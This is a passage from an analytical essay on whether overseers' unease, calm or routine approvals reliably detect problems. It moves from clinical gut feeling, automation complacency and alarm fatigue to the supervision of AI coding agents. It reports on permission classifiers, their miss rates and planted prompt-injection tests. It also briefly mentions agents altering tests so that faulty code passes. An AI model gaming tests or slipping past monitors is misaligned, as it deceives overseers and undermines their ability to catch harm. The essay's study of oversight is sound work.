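*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) found that gut feeling was much less informative in a larger group, 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors and nurse practitioners had a gut feeling about 20% of them. Of those children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest, and the paper's counts imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. After adjustment for other factors, including wheezing and the child's age, gut feeling had no detectable link with admission and no clear link with return visits for a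 worsening illness.

The clinicians still acted on their gut feelings, prescribing antibiotics to 82% of the children who prompted one and 26% of the others. The difference remained large after adjustment for how ill the child seemed. The antibiotics might have prevented some admissions and so hidden a real link between gut feelings and admission, but Turnbull and colleagues cite two studies in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

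The adjusted result means that the gut feeling added nothing detectable for someone who already had the full list of signs. The clinicians answered the gut-feeling question at the end of a form on which they had just recorded those signs, so the feeling very likely reflected them. An overseer without such a list would still learn something from the feeling, though not much if the likelihood ratio is only 1.9.

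Definitions explain part of the disagreement with the Belgian study, whose doctors had a gut feeling about only 3% of children. But when Turnbull and colleagues looked only at gut feelings about children who seemed mildly ill, they again found no link with admission. These cases also made up 3% of their sample. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Belgian study counted only serious infections that met diagnostic criteria, while the English one counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including croup and viral wheeze. Perhaps doctors can sense a serious infection but can't tell which children with croup will need admission.

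A third study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), followed 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga. Doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 children who turned out to have a serious bacterial infection, and about 19 of the other 116, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.1. The feeling is better described as informative but weak than as "not significantly predictive", the paper's phrase, because the confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 5.1 and a worthless sign would have a ratio of 1. In 21 of the 23 correct cases, the doctor had also noted a recognised warning sign such as drowsiness or shortness of breath. Parents' concern was a weaker sign, with a ratio of 1.4.

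The doctors in Riga were better at sensing that a child was fine. Of the children they felt reassured about, 44 had no serious infection and two did. The likelihood ratio was 8.8 in favour of the child being free of one. Having no gut feeling of danger was much less informative than feeling reassured.

| Feeling and outcome | Chance before the feeling | Likelihood ratio | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
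| Nurse's worry of 3 or 4, intensive care transfer (Romero-Brufau and colleagues) | 0.15% a day | 17.8 | 2.6% a day |
| Nurse's worry of 4, intensive care transfer (Romero-Brufau and colleagues) | 0.15% a day | 40.4 | 5.8% a day |
| Gut feeling despite a reassuring assessment, serious infection (Van den Bruel and colleagues) | 0.2% | 25.5 | 4% |
| Gut feeling, hospital admission within 30 days (Turnbull and colleagues) | 0.9% | about 1.9 | 1.8% |
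| Gut feeling, serious bacterial infection (Urbane and colleagues) | 28% | 3.1 | 55% |

Doctors' feeling that something was wrong was weaker evidence of serious infection in Riga than in Flanders. Even so, a child who prompted that feeling was far more likely to have a serious infection in Riga, because more than a quarter of the children seen there had one to begin with.

Carter, Roland and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, call the Belgian and Latvian findings contradictory (and swap them in their discussion). The two studies differ mostly in degree, since both ratios are above 1. Carter and colleagues nevertheless support Van den Bruel and colleagues' advice that a doctor with a gut feeling should always examine the child fully, consult someone more experienced and tell the parents what to watch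 for. These steps gather more information with little effort, and none commits the child to treatment. Many of the English clinicians went straight to antibiotics, which is harder to justify on such weak evidence.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Klein spent much of his studying experts who use it well. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but they mostly agreed. In their account, skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory.

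A feeling that something is wrong can carry information only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. An experienced fire commander's unease about a burning building is worth heeding because there is usually some sign that a building is about to collapse. A trader's hunch about a share price is not worth heeding, because the price already reflects any public information that could have predicted it.

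A strong feeling is no substitute for these conditions. Among the Mayo nurses, stronger worry was associated with higher risk. But Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is generally a poor guide to accuracy, because it often depends on how consistent the available information is, not how good it is. People also can't tell from how a hunch feels whether it comes from skill.

The hospital studies roughly fit this account. At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers confirmed 68% of the events flagged by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those flagged by more experienced nurses. In Riga, the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, although the numbers were small. But in the Belgian study, experience did not make gut feelings more accurate, and Turnbull and colleagues saw no sign that it did in England. The difference may be due to feedback, since a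 ward nurse often sees within hours whether a patient got worse, while a family doctor who sends a child home may never hear what happened. None of the studies tested this explanation.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of how well people's unease about AI agents predicts harm, so we can only ask how far supervising agents meets the two conditions. Supervising a coding agent meets them in part. An agent may repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes, and a programmer who reads its work every day can learn to recognise the early signs. Running the code often shows within minutes whether a suspicion was right. For mistakes like these, an experienced programmer's unease probably deserves a good deal of weight.

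An overseer's feeling that something is wrong deserves less weight when the harm is rare or slow to appear. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, and by then the overseer is unlikely to remember whether the change that caused it felt odd. If nobody ever finds the hole, the overseer wrongly learns that the change was safe. Kahneman and Klein consider picking out bad loans a poor task for intuition because so few borrowers default, and they recommend leaving it to an algorithm. Seriously harmful actions by an agent may be rarer than defaults.

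Intervening can also corrupt the feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, when an overseer halts an agent halfway through a code change, the unfinished code may not run, which looks like proof that the agent was going wrong.

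A company can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, and an overseer's sense of what was normal for the old model may mislead them about the new one. Sepsis, by contrast, looks much the same from one year to the next. Even when nothing changes, people's skill is often uneven. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a programmer who is good at sensing bad code may be unable to sense whether an agent is leaking private data, and the two hunches could seem equally convincing.

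Overseers could supply some of the missing feedback themselves. The Mayo nurses recorded how worried they were about every patient before anyone knew the outcome. A programmer could rate an agent's actions in the same way and later check a sample, including actions that didn't worry them, to find out how well their worry predicts problems.

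## Why do operators feel at ease while a system is failing?

An operator's calm is weak evidence that a system is working correctly. In the worked example, the operator was attentive enough to feel uneasy at 60% of harmful actions, yet their calm lowered the estimated chance of harm only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400. If a half-watching operator feels uneasy at 10% of harmful actions and 0.5% of correct ones, discomfort still has a likelihood ratio of 20, but calm lowers the estimate only to about 1 in 1,100. An operator who isn't watching at all is calm whatever the system does, so their calm is no evidence of safety.

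An operator's calm is evidence that the system is working only if the operator would probably have noticed a problem. Often they wouldn't have, because people watch a reliable system less closely, faulty work can look like good work, and people who only supervise a task may lose the skill they need to question the system's work.

### Reliable automation gets less attention

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on this in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the plane passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give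 bad advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Its users missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of them. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and its users followed an average of 3.92 of them, although checking the gauges or the map would have revealed the mistake.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still failed to watch for its mistakes, which suggests that how much operators say they trust a system is a poor guide to how closely they monitor it.

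In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no detectable benefit from having them work in pairs, adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, or telling them that they must check every instruction. Teaching students about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing draws their attention to an event the aid has missed.

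*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring automation too little. They argue that both result largely from where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice doesn't get rid of it.

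### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

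The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Earlier on the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing had gone wrong.

The car gave no warning that might have made the driver look up. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification from vehicle to bicycle to other, and never predicted her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take over. While driving, Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

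The NTSB calls the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and adds that the better an automated system is, the more complacent its operator is likely to become. This is a fair reading, but the driver was also clearly breaking the rules by streaming a television show at work, whereas Skitka's students were trying to do the job. We also can't tell from this case whether an attentive driver would have felt uneasy about the car's behaviour, because such a driver would have seen the person in the road.

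Her supervisors seem to have been at ease for similar reasons. Uber's cameras filmed its drivers, but managers usually watched the footage only after someone reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported her, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Yet when managers reviewed footage between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy.

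### When bad work looks good

An attentive overseer can still see nothing wrong, because language models write fluent text and tidy code whether or not the content is right. Overseers therefore can't rely on sloppy presentation, which often reveals careless human work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers similarly assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

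In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch faulty code that passes its tests. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, visibly wrong once and silently wrong once. The visibly wrong code failed the automatic checks and had a comment pointing out the problem, while the silently wrong code passed. Everyone had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee correct code.

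In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the silently wrong version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second (one outcome is missing). They usually did some checking even when they failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they went beyond the compulsory test. In 23 tasks the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 they looked into a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Five participants had this evidence but didn't see what it meant, and four others recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

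These were short exercises with planted defects, and the success rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the one involving refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how many defects a programmer would catch in ordinary work. The result about confidence is more likely to hold there, because confidence was about equally high on easy and hard defects.

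### What people felt when they missed a defect

Participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. On the task with the merged classes, which 11 of 12 participants failed, confidence still averaged 4.08.

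A watch that recorded participants' heart activity and breathing didn't detect any doubt that they had failed to put into words. None of its measures reliably separated correct code from faulty code, or the defects people fixed from those they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that averages over a whole task could hide a brief reaction. Eye movements weren't a reliable guide either, which is discouraging for attempts to detect automatically when a person should step in.

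People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than how sure they felt. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they succeeded, and only one of them gave that task the lower rating. These ratings are useful only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks, since people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than others. Finding the defect may also partly explain the higher ratings, because someone who finds one has to investigate and repair it, and will naturally feel thorough afterwards. Still, an overseer probably learns more by asking "did I check this less than I usually do?" than by asking "do I feel sure?"

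Seeing the agent fail may have sharpened people's attention, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The evidence may be weaker than that, because their figures are inconsistent. They also report that participants fixed 40% of all the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but these two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, the comparison becomes 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

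The evidence that participants improved between rounds is stronger. Success rates nearly doubled as people got better at finding defects, but their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed, and some said this made them check more carefully. Practice may also explain part of the improvement.

### Watching the agent and missing the page

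Supervision can also narrow what a person looks at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 web pages, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a confusingly worded question. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone. On the other eight, they supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. They watched recordings of it working, and letting the video run counted as approval.

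In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in four tasks and less often in two. (The paper's text gives the number of tasks where supervision helped as 14, which doesn't match its table.) Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes and from 45% to 82% for trick questions. Often people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided a manipulation they hadn't identified.

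Acting on discomfort succeeded in that study, but the test was easy. Every page contained a trick, so false alarms could not be penalised.

Supervisors also reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. With so few people, the gap could be chance, but the interviews suggest that supervisors did notice less. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

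Supervisors scored lowest on the five tasks where Operator, working without a supervisor in an earlier phase, had stopped to ask its user. In the other 11 tasks of that phase, it had avoided the manipulation. On a page that falsely implied people had to register, only 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone. Many participants regarded compulsory registration as normal. Asking an overseer about a doubtful step helps little if the step looks ordinary to the overseer, or if the overseer has approved so many steps that they no longer read them.

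### Losing the skill to doubt

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues restate the central one, the more a system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness decline, which leaves them least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition help explain why, since such intuition depends on practice and automation takes over most of that practice.

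*Looks Fine to Me* supports one part of this argument, that noticing faults takes skill. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programmers with less Python experience were not correspondingly less confident, so they apparently didn't feel uneasy even though they had more reason to.

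It is harder to establish whether supervising erodes skill, and a single laboratory session can't show it. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment said "my coding skills are getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues cite a range of studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker skills and less critical thinking, but theirs is a position paper, and they describe some of this evidence as initial or emerging. They also point out that people can lack the necessary skill from the start if they use an agent for work they never learned to do. For example, an experienced developer may rely too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language that is new to the developer.

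### When is it sensible to check less?

An overseer still need not check everything. In the worked example, even when a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, routine checks are worthwhile only if each is less than a tenth as bad as a needless stop. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks had felt low-stakes and so hadn't deserved much effort, which was reasonable.

Students with the automated aid did better overall in Skitka's experiment, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about automation's "seductively comforting displays". Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. Relying on the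 aid was worthwhile unless the mistakes it caused were more than about 1.8 times as bad as ordinary ones, which they might well be in a real cockpit.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss things when a computer is helping them. Organisations that see too much trust as the problem tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes. This criticism is fair, since a student who misses a gauge because the joystick needs constant attention may still judge the aid accurately.

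Complacency means monitoring a system less than is adequate, and how much is adequate depends partly on how often the system fails. An overseer's own experience can badly understate that failure rate. Suppose 10% of an agent's work contains a silent defect and the overseer catches 39% of these defects, the overall rate in *Looks Fine to Me*. The overseer will see a defect in only about 4% of the work and will count the rest as successes. To rely on the agent sensibly, the overseer needs an estimate of the failure rate from another source, such as a close audit of a random sample.

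The estimate also has to be good enough for the stakes. Even if all 73 of the Tempe driver's earlier trips had gone perfectly, they would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 4% per trip. That might justify glancing away from an agent that sorts photographs, but not looking away from the road.

Another sign of sensible reliance is that checking varies with the situation, which applies Lee and See's idea of resolution to behaviour. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work and looked closely at important work. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, and one said that when busy "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Asking overseers won't establish which group they are in, since people who miss defects feel about as confident as people who find them.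 A manager could instead plant a few harmless faults in important work and count how many the overseer catches.

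## What do repeated false alarms do to an operator's judgement?

A warning system can help an inattentive operator, but only if the operator responds. People learn how to respond partly from how often past warnings were right. If earlier alarms were false, they may respond slowly to a true one or ignore it, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. Alarm fatigue is the broader problem of people paying less attention to alarms because there are so many.

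Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong but never misses a failure, the operator can still be sure that nothing has failed while it is silent.

### An alarm that is often wrong

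*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this theory with 32 students. Each student tracked a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew beforehand which kind of mistake to expect.

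As predicted, students whose alarm missed failures kept checking the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of those failures, but their tracking was worse. When the alarm sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm.

False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures. The students with false alarms also tracked the target poorly before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though the alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may notice false alarms more than misses and so conclude that the whole system is unreliable. They also suggest that so many sounds may have been distracting.

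However, these students reported 93% of the real failures. They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms. These rates imply that they missed about three of the 40 failures and wrongly reported a failure in about 12 of the 40 normal trials. Most of their errors came from believing false alarms, which is the opposite of what the cry wolf story predicts. It was also reasonable for them to respond more slowly and check the gauge first, because 44% of the alarms were false. An extra second matters in a car, but hardly at all when a coding agent is waiting for an answer.

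False alarms don't always disrupt an operator's other work. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that as false alerts became more common, pilots complied with alerts less but did better at their other task. It also argues that some false alarms are justified.

### Why air traffic controllers don't seem to have the problem

Air traffic control computers warn controllers when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 of these alerts in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) and found that 45% were false, almost the same share as in the student experiment, with a range of 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. A companion paper,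 *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), found that aircraft came too close no more often at centres with more false alerts.

The controllers and the students faced nearly the same share of false alarms, so that share can't explain why they behaved differently. The more likely reason is that controllers have other good information. They follow the traffic as their main job, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Because they already understand the situation, they can easily dismiss a false alert. The students had to work out whether an awkward gauge was in range while doing something else. Consistent with this explanation, controllers complied less with alerts, and relied more on the system, when a conflict was hard to visualise.

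The study can't entirely rule out a cry wolf effect. Even at the best centre, more than a quarter of the alerts were false, so comparing centres would not show whether controllers at all of them had slowed by a similar amount. The result also may not hold where false alerts are far more common. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace to be false, so a controller there would have had almost no reason to act on an alert alone.

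A programmer who follows an agent's work closely is in much the same position as the controllers. One who leaves the agent running and returns only to answer its questions is closer to the students.

### Nurses who don't want to cry wolf

False alarms can also affect the people who raise them. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses at an Ontario hospital about calling the rapid response team. The nurses knew that worry alone was reason enough to call, but they described many reasons to hesitate. One imagined the team arriving and asking, "you guys call me again for this?" A junior nurse feared that colleagues would judge them for calling about something they could have managed. The hospital announced calls over its loudspeakers, which made calling more intimidating. If the patient's own doctors had said everything was under control,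 calling could feel like going behind their backs.

In the threshold formula, this embarrassment raises the risk at which a nurse calls for help. If failing to call for a patient who needs help is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary call, the nurse should call when the chance that the patient needs help is above 1/51, or about 2%. If embarrassment makes an unnecessary call feel five times as bad, the threshold rises to 5/55, or about 9%. At the Mayo Clinic, patients with the highest worry score had a 5.8% chance of moving to intensive care within a day. A nurse facing that risk would call with a 2% threshold but wait with a 9% one, even though the patient is just as ill and the nurse just as perceptive.

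The effect can be hard for managers to see. Reluctant nurses call only when the case is strong, so a larger share of their calls are justified. A hospital that judged its nurses by that share would think they were improving, even as more patients got worse without anyone calling.

Some of the reluctance is reasonable, because an unnecessary call may take a busy team away from a patient who needs it. But the nurses hear only the start of a call announced over the loudspeaker, not its end, so they may hold back even when the team is free.

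Fitzgerald and colleagues also learned what makes calling easier. One nurse said they were more willing to call again after members of the team told them it was fine to have called. Another had wanted only to consult the team, but the switchboard staff insisted on announcing an emergency to the whole hospital. A false alarm would have been much less disruptive if nurses could have asked the team a question without that announcement.

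The six nurses were volunteers, and their interviewer worked on the hospital's rapid response team, which may have discouraged criticism of the team. The interviews show why nurses hesitate to call, but not how often that hesitation delays a call. Still, an engineer considering halting a colleague's agent overnight could easily have the same worries.

### Approving every command

Approval prompts can cause a similar fatigue. When Claude Code users choose manual approval, the agent asks permission before many of its actions, whether or not anything looks wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier that blocks actions it flags as dangerous. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that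 the agent can safely work with fewer interruptions.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve permission prompts by reflex. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of this than the 97% approval rate. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate can't establish reflexive approval alone, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. People may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

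Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Once in each tester's session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't fall. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the later figure may include more of them. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers protecting a real system might do better.

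A person who reviews commands this way adds little to the classifier. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. They blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and allowed the other 800. The commands that fooled the classifier seem to have looked harmless to people too.

Anthropic reports a similar gap in real work. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users chose which mode to use and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

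*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found signs of habituation in people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for the agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they put less effort into comments, while approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust alone, but approval rates can't show whether the later decisions were worse.

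### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% in Anthropic's test, so the false alarm rate matters as much as the hit rate. The August announcement doesn't give a false alarm rate. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At these rates, the classifier is about 200 times as likely to block an action of this kind as a harmless one. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

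A false alarm from the classifier also causes little disruption. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task, and a person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. Even so, Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

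Independent researchers have measured higher false alarm rates. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode and four other systems that restrict what agents can do. Auto mode refused 4 to 8 of 316 legitimate actions, depending on the run, fewer than any of the other systems. But it allowed about 30% of the actions that a task didn't need, weighted by how harmful they could be, while the standard versions of the others allowed about 8% to 13%. This suggests that auto mode has a high criterion for blocking, which keeps false alarms rare but leads to more misses.

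*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command. In one task of each pair, the command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe tasks, while 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues were also testing a rival system of their own, and they ran auto mode with models from other companies, so it may normally perform better.

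| Test of auto mode | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' real sessions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to 1,053 testers | No figure | 11% |
| Sharma and colleagues, actions the task didn't need | 1.3–2.5% | 30%, weighted by harm |
| Wu and colleagues, harm hidden in a tool | 3.9% | 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm |

The miss rates vary so much because the tests pose very different problems. A harmless-looking command that runs a harmful tool is harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that results also change substantially depending on whether the user's request states what the agent may do.

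Wu and colleagues' system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives an AI monitor a report of what changed. Without that report, the monitor blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones still ended in harm. With it, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. People who answer approval prompts also lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

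Anthropic also commissioned tests from outside companies. In one, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with instructions planted in material the models read, and none succeeded in auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about such attacks, welcomed the result but wanted "more independent confirmation". The result is also weak evidence that the classifier itself helps, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it.

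### Being asked and choosing to step in

A prompt that appears before every command doesn't help the user tell safe commands from harmful ones, because it is equally likely to appear before either (a likelihood ratio of 1). The user has to find any sign of danger in the command itself, often while busy with something else, and approving is the quickest way to resume work. By contrast, someone who is free to interrupt does so only when something catches their attention, so the interruption is evidence that something may be wrong.

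*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt more often. Someone who has stopped reading prompts may therefore still be paying attention to the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent, so software makers shouldn't treat it as permission to approve similar actions in future.

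Letting users interrupt at any time has a serious weakness, though, because the agent doesn't wait for them. It may delete files before the user notices, and a user who isn't watching will never interrupt. A prompt holds the action until somebody answers, so prompts are most useful before irreversible actions, provided that prompts are rare enough for people to read them.

A classifier could make prompts rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, asking about every action produces 1,000 prompts for each harmful one. Asking only when a classifier with Anthropic's reported error rates flagged an action would produce about five prompts per 1,000 actions, and roughly one in six of those prompts would concern a harmful action. The classifier would let about one in six harmful actions through without asking, while the testers in Anthropic's study approved more than five in six. It is still uncertain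 whether people would read those five prompts properly. The student experiment gives some reason for hope, since participants still caught 93% of real failures when nearly half of their alarms were false, but here more than 80% of the alarms would be false.

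## How often is the odd-looking action right?

The estimate that more than 80% of such prompts would be false alarms assumes that one action in 1,000 is harmful. In practice, overseers need to know how often the actions that look odd to them are correct. An odd-looking action may be correct, a mistake that the agent fixes a few steps later, or a mistake that stays in the finished work. An overseer watching it can easily feel the same in all three cases.

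Stopping a correct action wastes work, and so does stopping a mistake that the agent was about to fix. Intervening is most useful when a mistake would otherwise last or do damage before the agent corrected it. Self-correction lowers L, the average loss from a miss in the threshold formula. If half of an agent's errors correct themselves harmlessly, L falls by half and a threshold of 1% rises to about 2%.

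### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which Go players traditionally considered too high to secure territory and too low to build influence. *Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* quotes Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating, as saying "I thought it was a mistake", and Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who was also watching, as saying "It's not a human move." Fan Hui needed about ten seconds to see how the move fitted in.

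AlphaGo won the game. A win can't prove that any one move was right, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues*, Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading.

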